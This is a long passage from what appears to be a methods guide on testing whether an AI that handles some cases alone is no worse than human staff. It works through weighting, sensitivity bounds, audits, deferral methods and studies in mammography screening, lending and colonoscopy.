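Suppose m wrongly predicts 90% success for easy cases, where humans succeed on 95%, and correctly predicts 70% for hard ones. Its predictions add up to 6,440 successes on the 7,200 AI-kept cases. On the humans' 1,000 easy cases, it predicted 900 successes and there were 950. Those 50 extra successes count 7 times each, which adds 350 and brings the total to the correct 6,790. If instead m is right and g is wrong, m's errors average zero among similar cases, so the faulty weights don't bias the estimate. The estimate is therefore sound, in a large enough sample, if either model is right. If the records lack an important reason for the routing, both models lack it, and the method can't correct the resulting bias.

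### Why a fixed cutoff leaves nothing to weight

When a strict cutoff on a recorded score assigns cases, g is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, so the two groups don't overlap. The weight g/(1 − g) is then zero for every human-handled case, and every overlap weight is also zero. The only remaining option is a prediction model, which has to extrapolate across the cutoff.

In the chatbot example from the last section, humans handle the 3,000 requests that score above 70. A straight line fitted to their results and extended below 70 would give the right human success rate for the AI's 7,000 requests, 95.5%. Even if the analyst knew that a straight line was the right shape, the estimate's 95% interval would extend about 6 percentage points either way, because the AI's requests score 35 on average, far below the humans' average of 85. She doesn't know that the line is right, because a curve that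 flattens out below 70 would fit the same records equally well.

### How the German radiologists chose

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the PRAIM study in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It analysed 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination independently. If either found it suspicious, they discussed it with a senior colleague, who helped decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

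The 119 radiologists could use either their usual software or a viewer with AI from the Berlin company Vara. The AI viewer tagged examinations that looked clearly unsuspicious as "normal". It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI rated it highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women and the control group had 201,079.

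Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination. Users told the researchers during the study that some radiologists looked at the worklist, read everything tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, and then switched to the old software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, a feature that helps with suspicious cases, and because marks made in one viewer didn't display properly in the other when colleagues met to discuss a case.

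As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group. This imbalance mattered because nearly all the cancers were in the other examinations, and the AI group had about 13% fewer of those in proportion to its size. In an illustration published with the study, Eisemann and colleagues show that using AI for 66.8% of one kind of examination and 61.7% of the other can create a false difference of 13.6% in cancer detection. Because of this problem, they had to abandon their original analysis plan.

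### What the adjustment changed

The new analysis estimated each examination's propensity score from the AI's tag and the *reader set*, the radiologists who read that examination. Because some reader sets hardly ever used the AI viewer and others nearly always did, Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weights. In a simulation beforehand, this was the only method they tried that removed the bias and still had enough statistical power.

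The published counts also allow stratification by tag alone, which separates the effects of the two adjustments. Each cell gives the AI group first.

| Per 1,000 women | No adjustment | Adjusted for the tag only | Published result (tag and reader set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 and 6.0 | 6.9 and 5.6 | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 44.5 and 38.4 | 46.6 and 36.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 |

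Adjusting for the tag changes the cancer result the most. The AI group's lead grows from 8% to 23% when the comparison is between examinations with the same tag, and is 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) in the published result.

Adjusting only for the tag makes the AI group look worse on recalls, with 28% more. The change to 2.5% fewer recalls (−6.5% to +1.7%) comes entirely from also adjusting for the reader sets. The most likely explanation is that the radiologists who used AI most were ones who recall many women anyway. The study's limits were 10% lower detection and 10% more recalls. AI support met both limits and was superior on detection.

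But part of the change may have come from the weights changing which examinations the comparison represents. Of the 547 reader sets, 387 contributed examinations to the AI group and 485 to the control group, so 222 sets appear in only one group and can't be compared across groups. If the AI raised recalls among radiologists who used it for everything, this analysis could hardly detect it. Both weighted recall rates are below the study's overall rate of 41.9 per 1,000, which confirms that the weighted examinations differ from the typical ones. The researchers got similar results with inverse-probability weights after dropping the most extreme propensity scores, but dropping those scores excludes much the same radiologists.

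### The causal graph

To decide what to adjust for, the researchers drew a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. Two sets of arrows matter most. The reader set affects both the choice of viewer and the chance of finding a cancer, since radiologists differ in skill and in how much they like AI. The presence of cancer affects whether a cancer is found and also affects the AI's tag, which affects the choice of viewer.

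Nobody can adjust for the presence of cancer, because nobody knows which women had cancers that everyone missed. But if cancer influences the choice of viewer *only* through the tag, comparing examinations with the same tag is enough. The study could make this comparison because the software had processed every woman's images, including those that radiologists read without it. Otherwise, the records would have shown that 59.4% of examinations in the software group were tagged "normal", with no matching figure for the control group. A chat service can easily do the same by storing its routing score for every conversation, including the ones that staff take.

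The adjustment could still leave bias if the choice of software also depended on the image itself. A radiologist might open an examination in the AI viewer, see something worrying, and switch to the old software for its better zoom. Within each tag, the control group would then contain more of the suspicious examinations. This would understate how many cancers AI support finds, but it would also make the recall rate with AI support look better than it is.

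The graph implies 12 statistical relationships that the data should satisfy, and all 12 held. Although these tests can reveal conflicts between the graph and the records, they can't rule out a reason for switching that nobody recorded.

The tag is also coarse, because it records only whether the AI's score for an examination, from 0 to 1, counted as "normal". Among the examinations not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. This difference may disappear when the same radiologists are compared, but if it doesn't, it favours the AI group on detection.

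### How much bias the checks allow

Several checks barely changed the result. Also adjusting for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist left the increase in detection at 17.6%. Adjusting for individual readers instead of reader sets gave 19.0%. These checks all use recorded features, so they provide little evidence about unrecorded ones.

The researchers also ran a placebo analysis. They replaced the AI with an intervention that does nothing, kept the radiologists' habit of choosing by tag, and applied the same weighting. Any remaining difference would have to come from bias or chance. That difference was 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to +11.6%, which Eisemann and colleagues interpreted as "no residual confounding".

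That is another case of treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". The interval is compatible with the method inflating detection in the AI group by up to 11.6%. If the inflation were that large, the true increase would be about 5% (1.176 / 1.116), and the lower end of its interval would fall from +5.7% to about −5%. AI support would still be non-inferior with the 10% margin, but no longer superior. A bias of −9.9% would instead put the true increase at about 31%.

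The recall result is more fragile. A bias of about 8% in the AI's favour would be enough to push the upper limit past the margin. Adjusting for reader sets alone moved the estimate by far more than that.

This kind of placebo can also include only the habits that researchers know about. If it assigned the fake intervention by tag and reader set, it tested whether the weighting removes bias from those two sources. It would miss bias from radiologists who switched viewers because of what they saw. A tougher check would be to look for an "effect" on something the AI can't have influenced, such as whether the woman had been recalled in an earlier screening round. A chat service could use the customer's ratings from before it introduced the AI.

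### Cancers found through the safety net

The safety net provides evidence that depends much less on weighting. Radiologists saw its alert 2,233 times, each time after calling the examination unsuspicious, and changed their minds 1,077 times. This led to 204 cancer diagnoses that, according to Eisemann and colleagues, would otherwise have been missed. If so, the alert raised detection in the AI group by 14%, from 1,475 cancers to 1,679, which is reasonably close to the weighted estimate.

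It probably gives the AI slightly too much credit. In more than half of the AI group, only one reader used the AI viewer, and the other reader might have flagged some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists who expect an alert may also read less carefully the first time. Still, the AI very likely found some extra cancers.

The safety net accounts for less of the increase in DCIS (ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts). According to the weighted analysis, radiologists using AI support found 0.6 more cases per 1,000 women (interval 0.3 to 0.8), but only 61 cases, or about 0.2 per 1,000, came from the safety net. The rest could come from radiologists having more time for difficult examinations, from the different mix of examinations after weighting, or from bias that the adjustment didn't remove.

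This matters because DCIS may never become dangerous. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 (interval for the relative change: −4.3% to +21.3%), which shows non-inferiority but not superiority. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000 (−48.4% to −1.4%). With so many subgroups, chance could easily produce one such result, and missing data could also have contributed, since more tumours in the AI group had no recorded grade. But an evaluator who cared mainly about aggressive cancers could not call AI support non-inferior on this evidence.

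The researchers themselves raise the concern about overdiagnosis. They answer that some of the extra DCIS may be cancers caught before they turn invasive, and that two to three years of follow-up should help show how many.

Vara paid for the study and took part in its design, data collection, interpretation and writing. Eisemann and colleagues disclose that three authors were Vara employees with stock options and that five authors who participated as radiologists were Vara customers. They also published the anonymised data and the code, so others can redo the weighting.

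### The scenario in which nobody reads the "normal" scans

Two radiologists read every examination in both groups, so AI handled no cases alone in PRAIM. The study compared radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't, so it didn't measure how AI compares with a human reader. Yet Alexander Katalinic, who led the study, told Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* that AI is "at least as good as a human reader". Stefan Bunk of Vara suggested in the same article that AI could replace one of the two readers, which ScreenTrustCAD tested but PRAIM did not.

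The PRAIM researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if no one had read the examinations tagged normal, which were 56.7% of the total. This is the closest the study comes to measuring AI-kept cases. They removed the AI group's recalls and cancers among those examinations and repeated the weighted comparison. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (4.9% to 29.9%), and recalls would have been 15.0% lower.

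Radiologists did read the scans counted as saved work, so the saving is theoretical, although Vara's *PRAIM*, a post on the company's site, calls it "not a theoretical efficiency gain". The 16.7% gain also comes from the wrong cases for judging an AI that works alone because, as in the AITIC trial, all of it arises in the examinations that radiologists read, many with the AI's help.

The control group gives a human baseline for the examinations the AI would keep. Its radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations tagged normal, or 0.23 per 1,000, close to the rate among low-scoring examinations in the MASAI trial. They recalled 1,162 women to find these cancers, and each cancer took about 8,600 readings and 45 false alarms. It is reasonable to argue that cancers are too rare in these scans to justify reading them, but these figures don't show that the AI matches radiologists on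 them.

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Chance or differences between the radiologists could explain much of the gap, but seeing the word "normal" may also have made radiologists less watchful. If it did, the small drop from 17.6% to 16.7% understates the value of having humans read these scans.

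In September 2026 Vara announced European clearance for software that works this way in organised screening. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reports that the AI may now close examinations it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist looking at them, and objects that the company's headline study tested a different mode. The clearance requires only one radiologist for the remaining examinations, whereas even PRAIM's simulated scenario kept two. PRAIM therefore neither observed nor simulated a programme that uses the AI to clear scans and also drops the second reader.

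## Setting limits on the answer when routing used unrecorded information

Adjustment can't remove bias that comes from unrecorded information, but an analyst who can't run an experiment can still use the records to rule out some answers. The result is a range instead of a single number. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls a quantity *partially identified* if more than one value of it is compatible with the observed data.

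### The range without any assumptions

In the example service, the AI succeeded on 6,540 of the 7,200 cases it kept, or 90.8%. Humans could have succeeded on anywhere from none to all of them, so the AI's effect on these cases lies between −9.2 points (90.8 − 100) and +90.8 points (90.8 − 0). This range includes the true effect, −3.5 points, but is too wide to show whether the AI did better or worse than humans would have.

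The effect across all 10,000 cases depends on two unknowns, because the service also doesn't know how the AI would have done on the escalated cases. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, gives a general method of counting every missing result first as a failure and then as a success. This puts the AI's success rate between 65.4% and 93.4%, the humans' between 22.1% and 94.1%, and the effect between −28.7 and +71.3 points. If the service can run the AI on the escalated cases afterwards, the AI's rate is known to be 83.6%, and the range for the effect narrows to between −10.5 and +61.5 points.

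The economist Charles Manski applied these *worst-case bounds* to causal effects in 1990. The statistician William Cochran had tried the same idea in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, but gave it up because the ranges were so wide. As *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) points out, worst-case bounds on an effect always include zero, so they can never show whether the AI is better or worse than humans. A non-inferiority test requires less, because only the lower end of the range has to clear the margin.

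### Assuming that the AI keeps the easier cases

A *monotonicity assumption* fixes the direction of a difference but not its size. The natural one here is that humans would do at least as well on the cases the AI kept as they do on the escalated ones. Under this assumption, their success rate on the kept cases is at least 78.9%, and the effect lies between −9.2 and +11.9 points.

As with the chats that pass to a human partway, this assumption makes the raw gap in success rates the best possible result for the AI, which keeps people from overrating it. The assumption doesn't change the lower end of the range, so it doesn't help the AI pass the non-inferiority test, which depends on that end.

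This assumption can also be wrong. In the earlier example where staff choose first and the AI succeeds on 65.0% of its mostly hard cases, it would put the effect between −35.0 and −29.3 points, but the true effect is −13.9 points.

A service can check the assumption by running its routing rule on cases from before it had the AI. If staff did worse on the cases the rule would have left to the AI, the assumption was false for those cases. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) propose similar checks for a related problem, predicting the effect of an updated model from a trial of older ones. They assume, for example, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. If patients in the trial did better under a model that was wrong about them than under one that was right, that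 assumption is false. They stress that passing such a check proves little, because an assumption can hold on average and fail for individuals, or hold for the tested models and fail for the next one.

### The AI's own failure rate as a limit

The lower end of the worst-case range is more useful than it looks. Humans can't succeed on more than 100% of the AI's cases, so they can't beat the AI by more than the AI's own failure rate, f:

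$$D_{kept}=p_{AI}-p_H\;\ge\;p_{AI}-1=-f.$$

If the AI's failure rate f is below the margin, the AI meets the criterion, and no human baseline is needed to show it. For example, an AI that fails on 2% of its cases can't be more than 2 percentage points worse on those cases than the best worker in the company, however the service routed them.

The example's AI fails on 9.2% of its cases, so this argument can't show that it is at most 3 points worse than humans. It can't show that the AI is worse either, since humans might fail just as often. The argument is useless when poor outcomes are common whoever handles the case, as with the 43% of Taobao customers who came back within a week.

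A low overall failure rate can also hide a high failure rate on hard cases. If an AI failed on 1% of the example's 7,000 easy cases and half of the 200 hard ones, its overall failure rate would be 2.4%. It would pass with a 3-point margin, although humans might fail up to 50 percentage points less often on the hard cases.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate the failure rate f, the service has to check a random sample of all AI-kept cases, including chats that the customer abandoned. The chance of finding no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If an audit of 300 cases finds no failures, the rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For any large sample with no failures, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of cases.

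A 3-point margin needs only 99 cases with no failures, or 122 if the service wants the same 2.5% risk of passing a bad AI as in the usual non-inferiority test. An audit of 300 cases can include up to three failures and still pass by either standard. An AI that fails on 1% of cases has about a 65% chance of passing this larger audit. One that fails on 2% has only a 15% chance, and would need an audit of about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance. An audit that size takes a lot of checking, but no human has to redo any of the cases.

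This calculation holds only if the auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, finding no failures in 300 cases only puts the true failure rate below 2%. Blind grading helps, and the service can plant some known failures to see how many the auditors catch. If the auditors can't find out what happened in six of the 300 cases, the cautious choice is to count all six as failures, which raises the limit to almost 4%.

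### Why complaints can't replace the audit

Complaints are free to collect but, like repeat contacts, they miss customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. In the example, the AI fails on 9.2% of 7,200 cases. If 5% of the customers it failed complain, the service receives 33 complaints, which is under 0.5% of cases. Justified complaints therefore set only a lower limit on the number of failures, and the argument needs an upper limit.

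A complaint is a *proxy outcome*, a recorded event that stands in for an unrecorded one. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes when a proxy can help. A lender might use credit card defaults to learn about applicants who never got a loan. It has to assume that the proxy matches the true outcome as often for these applicants as for those who did get one. The equivalent assumption for complaints is that customers notice and report the AI's failures as reliably as they report failures by staff. Customers could easily miss a chatbot's errors when the answers are fluent and confident, so the service would need an audit to check this assumption.

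### How good would humans have to be?

An analyst can also ask what human success rate on the AI's cases would change the verdict. With a 3-point margin, this *tipping point* is 90.8 + 3 = 93.8%. If humans would have succeeded on more than 93.8% of these cases, the AI fails.

People who know the work can then judge whether such a rate is plausible. Staff succeed on 78.9% of the escalated cases, so their success rate on the AI's cases would have to be 14.9 points higher. A gap that large would be surprising if the routing were haphazard, but it is more plausible here because this service deliberately leaves easy cases to the AI.

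Records from before the AI was introduced allow a more precise judgment. Suppose staff back then received the same mix of cases that arrives now, and did as well as they do now on the kind that the service escalates. If they had succeeded on 93.8% of the kind that the AI now handles, their success rate on all cases would have been 89.7%. Staff in the example succeeded on 90.0%, so the AI fails, but so narrowly that a slightly different mix of cases would reverse the result.

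### Capping the influence of unrecorded information

Sensitivity models limit how strongly unrecorded information can have shifted the routing. The most common is the *marginal sensitivity model*, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006. Let g(x) be the probability that the AI handles a case with recorded features x, and g(x,u) the probability for someone who also knows the unrecorded information u, such as the customer's tone. The model assumes that

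$$\frac{1}{\Lambda}\;\le\;\frac{g(x,u)}{1-g(x,u)}\bigg/\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}\;\le\;\Lambda.$$

If Λ is 1, routing depended only on the recorded features. If Λ is 2, the tone can at most double or halve the odds that a case stays with the AI. In the example, 87.5% of easy cases stay with the AI, which is odds of 7 to 1. With Λ = 2, the odds for any particular easy case are between 3.5 to 1 and 14 to 1, so its chance of staying is between 78% and 93%.

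In the weighted comparison, each human-handled case can then count for between half and twice its usual weight. Humans fail on 5% of the easy cases they handle, so they would fail on between 2.5% and 10% of the AI's easy cases. They fail on 30% of the hard cases they handle, so they would fail on between 15% and 60% of the AI's hard cases.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the range. For the example service, leaving sampling error aside, the report would look like this:

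| Assumption | Effect on AI-kept cases, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −9.2 to +90.8 |
| Humans do at least as well on AI-kept cases as on escalated ones | −9.2 to +11.9 |
| Λ = 2, among cases with the same easy or hard label | −6.3 to +2.2 |
| Λ = 1.5, likewise | −5.4 to −0.6 |
| Λ = 1, so nothing unrecorded mattered | −3.5 |

With a 5-point margin, the AI passes if Λ is 1 but no longer passes once Λ exceeds about 1.37. The finding that the AI is worse than humans holds until Λ reaches about 1.61.

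A cap that is too low can lead an analyst to a confident but wrong conclusion. If the service had never recorded which cases were easy, an analyst using Λ = 2 would get a range of +1.4 to +33.0 points and conclude that the AI was better than humans. The true value, −3.5 points, lies outside that range because case difficulty shifts the routing odds by a factor of up to 23, far more than the cap of 2 allows.

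### Loans that the bank never made

Rambachan and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. About a third led to a loan, so nobody knows how many of the other applicants would have defaulted. The bank had rejected some of them, and others had declined its offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one.

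The researchers tested a credit score under the assumption that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as similar applicants with one, but at most Γ times as likely. When Γ was 1, the score's mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted risk and what happened) was 0.143. When Γ was 2, it could be between 0.138 and 0.182. On a measure of how well the score ranked applicants by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the result was 0.637 when Γ was 1 and could be between 0.575 and 0.705 when Γ was 1.5.

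The gap between income groups was more robust. With Γ = 1, the error was 24% larger for applicants with below-median incomes than for the rest. The two groups' ranges did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69, which Rambachan and colleagues call the "breakdown" level. To dismiss the gap, a critic would have to argue that applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

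The study evaluates a score on its own. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) shows that comparing an algorithm with humans can be easier, because missing outcomes don't affect the comparison where the two would decide alike. Suppose doctors turn down 750 of 1,000 patients for a care programme, and an algorithm would have turned down 700 of the same 750. Nobody learns which of the 750 needed the programme. If we calculate separate accuracy ranges for the doctors and the algorithm and then subtract, the range for the difference is 150 percentage points wide. But the 700 patients both would turn down add equally to both accuracies. Only the other 50 can change the difference, so its range is actually 10 points wide.

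Guerdan and colleagues tried this on about 48,000 synthetic records modelled on a real programme for high-risk patients. They used the marginal sensitivity model to limit the influence of unrecorded information, and compared an algorithm alone with doctors who also saw its score. The share of rejected patients who truly didn't need the programme was smaller for the algorithm alone than for the doctors. The usual method, which calculates a separate range for each policy and subtracts one from the other, couldn't establish this difference for the patients as a whole. They warn that synthetic data can't show which policy is better in practice.

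### Using the ranges to decide which cases to escalate

A system can also use such ranges to choose which cases to hand to humans. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (2021) describes an early version that defers to an expert whenever the range for a treatment's effect includes zero. Two later papers on this approach appeared at the AI conference AAAI, in 2025 and 2026.

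*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2025; preprint 2023) mentions call-centre staff who choose a customer's compensation partly by the emotion in the caller's voice, which an old computer system can't record. Its toy example fits that setting. Suppose half of the callers are upset. A refund is worth 2 points to an upset caller and nothing to a calm one, while an apology is worth 1 point to a calm caller and nothing to an upset one. Staff give refunds to 80% of upset callers and 20% of calm ones, and apologise to the rest, which averages 1.2 points per call.

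An AI that can't hear emotion and refunds everyone would average 1.0 points. But 80% of the refunds in the records went to upset callers, so the recorded refunds average 1.6 points, and an analyst who trusted the records would replace the staff with the AI. Gao and Yin's method assumes a cap on the influence of unrecorded information and evaluates the AI by its worst case under that cap. With a cap of 4, which is correct here, the worst case is 1.0 points, so an analyst using the method would leave the calls with the staff.

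In the main simulation, the true cap was about 12. The method beat humans working alone when the assumed cap was near that value, whereas a cautious algorithm without deferral almost never beat them. On loan and stroke data with simulated experts, assuming too large a cap reduced the gains but didn't eliminate them.

In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate a range of possible outcomes for each of two actions. They set the target probability of deferring to the length of the overlap divided by the total length the two ranges cover. If one action would score between 5 and 15 and the other between 8 and 18, the target probability is 7/13, or about 0.54.

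They repeated Gao and Yin's simulation, and the new method did better than the earlier ones at almost every assumed cap. The earlier methods got worse when the assumed cap was far from the true one, but the new method stayed stable. This stability matters more than the better results, because the people running a real service never know the true cap. On a partly simulated infant health data set, the new method also deferred less than a third as often as a competing method from 2024.

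But the overlap rule doesn't fit a non-inferiority standard well. If both actions are certain to score between 9.9 and 10.1, their ranges overlap completely and the system defers, although a wrong choice could lose at most 0.2 points. A service with a non-inferiority margin should escalate a case only when the possible loss exceeds that margin. Both papers also tested their methods on hidden information that the researchers created, so neither shows how large the caps are in real services.

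### Who should justify the assumptions

Whether the AI passes can depend on the cap on hidden influences as well as on the margin, and no one can confirm the cap from the service's records. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes policymakers choosing the cap based on their prior beliefs. This is a weak safeguard if the manager who bought the AI makes that choice.

A different problem, raised by Rambachan and colleagues, is that it is hard to say how strongly unrecorded information swayed the past choices of judges, doctors or managers. They prefer to set limits on the outcomes directly. In the example, this means asking whether staff would fail at least half as often on the AI's easy cases as on the easy cases they get now. Assuming that they would gives the same lower limit as Λ = 2. Experienced workers can answer this question more easily than one about odds.

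Supervisors should therefore explain why they took cases over, and somebody with no stake in the result should set the cap before seeing any outcomes. Whoever claims that the AI is no worse than a human has the burden of proof. A vendor that makes this claim should show that it holds at that cap and publish the tipping point, so that a sceptic can check the claim against a stricter cap.

Replacing the assumption with an experiment often requires fewer records. The expected interval from the 5% random holdout, −6.0 to −1.0 points, is narrower than the range for Λ = 2, even though that range uses all 10,000 records and doesn't yet include sampling error.

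## How human performance changes once AI takes some of the cases

How often humans would succeed on the AI's cases is hard to estimate, partly because it can change. Once an AI takes some of the work, staff get a different mix of cases at a different pace, and may work differently. Statisticians call it *interference* when the routing of one case changes the result of another. For example, if the AI handles password resets, staff may spend the extra time on a disputed bill.

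Interference means that a human would get a different result on the *same* case, so a drop in the staff's success rate doesn't prove it. In the example service, staff would succeed on 90.0% of all cases but succeed on only 78.9% of the escalated ones, although they are just as good at each kind of case as before. Similarly, in the experiment by Choi and colleagues, human debt collectors' day-6 results fell because a better AI had already collected the easier debts.

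### Three human baselines

Suppose a year of working beside the AI has made the example service's staff 2 points worse on the kind of case the AI keeps, and that last year's cases were slightly easier than today's. The AI's 90.8% then has three possible human baselines:

| Human baseline | How to measure it | Success rate | AI minus humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans before the AI | Old records | 95.0% | −4.2 points |
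| Humans now, beside the AI | Random holdout | 92.3% | −1.5 points |
| Humans today, in a service without AI | A separate human-only group | 94.3% | −3.5 points |

With a 3-point margin and enough data, the AI passes when compared with humans now and fails against the other two baselines. A random holdout gives the middle of the three figures because the held-out cases go to staff whose work the AI has already changed.

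Write Y(human; r) for a case's result when a human handles it and the AI takes other cases under routing rule r, and Y(human; 0) for the result when the AI takes none. Then

$$\underbrace{E[Y(\text{AI})-Y(\text{human};0)]}_{-3.5}=\underbrace{E[Y(\text{AI})-Y(\text{human};r)]}_{-1.5}+\underbrace{E[Y(\text{human};r)-Y(\text{human};0)]}_{-2.0}.$$

The last term is the AI's effect on the staff. An acceptance test should normally compare the AI with humans working in a service without AI, because otherwise the AI can pass by making the humans worse. Records from before the AI was introduced are a poor substitute if the cases have changed since. Current staff, working alongside the AI, are the right baseline for small decisions, such as whether to give one topic back to staff next week. They may also be the only realistic alternative to the AI for a company that has already let most of its staff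 go, which is a good reason to run the acceptance test before letting them go.

### Fewer routine calls

The Translational Research Center's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (2025) summarises an experiment that Luo and colleagues ran with a telemarketing company selling credit cards. The researchers randomly assigned 3,144 potential customers to all-human teams or to teams in which a chatbot made the first contact and passed on only serious leads. The 40 human agents came from the top and bottom skill tiers. Compared with agents on all-human teams, agents with the chatbot's help answered 2.33 times as many questions outside its training and nearly doubled sales.

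Sales per conversation would have risen even if the agents had worked as before, because the chatbot had screened out uninterested customers. To show a gain for the company, an analyst has to measure sales per customer originally assigned, and even that figure combines the chatbot's work with the agents'.

Interviews with the agents give better evidence of interference. Luo, Jia and colleagues report in *From Mundane to Creative* that agents without the chatbot spent most of their time on unanswered calls, hang-ups and very short conversations. With it, they talked to real prospects almost all the time. Skilled agents said this improved their mood and gave them ideas for new scripts. Less skilled agents found the remaining customers hard to persuade and became nervous and demoralised. The same routing can therefore shift workers' baselines in different directions, up for some and down for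 others.

The higher ratings on Taobao's ineligible chats suggest that having more attention to spare may also help humans with cases the AI never handles. In radiology, however, *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) notes that nobody has documented whether radiologists spend the time saved by AI triage on complex cases.

### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. When a target is rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they flag something.

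The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so the frequency of cancer wasn't the only difference. Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people miss more targets when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that misses rose from 7% to 16% and then 30% as targets fell from 50% of images to 10% and then 1%. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such rise, even among novices, possibly because its task was easy.

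An AI that clears low-risk scans makes cancer more common among the rest. In the Spanish AITIC trial, radiologists reading without AI found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations overall, but about 16 per 1,000 among those the AI didn't clear. The higher frequency might make radiologists slightly more alert, but the effect is probably small. Evans and colleagues' own test cases raised the frequency of cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, an increase they considered too small to matter.

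How often cancer appears matters more when an evaluator designs a test. If half the scans in a test set show cancer, radiologists may do much better than they would in the clinic, which makes the AI look worse. If a clinic instead gives radiologists a separate pile of scans that the AI would have cleared, they may miss more cancers than usual. Mixing held-out scans into the ordinary queue avoids both problems.

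### Telling staff that the AI has deferred

Simulations of AI systems that hand over difficult cases usually assume that people handle those cases as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. They had no AI for the first three patients. For the other six, a random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be wrong.

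| On conditions where the AI was likely to be wrong | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. When the AI gave no output about a condition, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it. But missed treatments were about equally common in both AI groups, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain some of them. The clinicians were also answering a survey, not treating real patients.

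Even a small drop in staff performance on escalated cases can change the conclusion. In the example, the mixed service falls 2.5 points short of humans alone if staff do as well on these cases as they would without AI. If they do 2 points worse on the 2,800 escalated cases, the service loses another 56 successes, and the shortfall grows to 3.1 points, which exceeds the 3-point margin.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

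*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on or off depending on the day, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

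| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI, without it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without the AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues warn that the same decline may have affected the comparison groups in earlier randomised trials, making AI look more helpful than it was.

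The result of a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin would depend here on the baseline. By a standard calculation from the counts, colonoscopy with the AI passes when compared with colonoscopy without it in the same period, at 3.0 points better (−1.5 to +7.5), but fails when compared with colonoscopy before the AI, at 3.1 points worse (−7.5 to +1.4).

But the study is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier or had different patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the study had no comparison centres without AI to show what else had changed.

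Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. Among the 14 male doctors it fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that large drops at centres with high initial rates could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't change.

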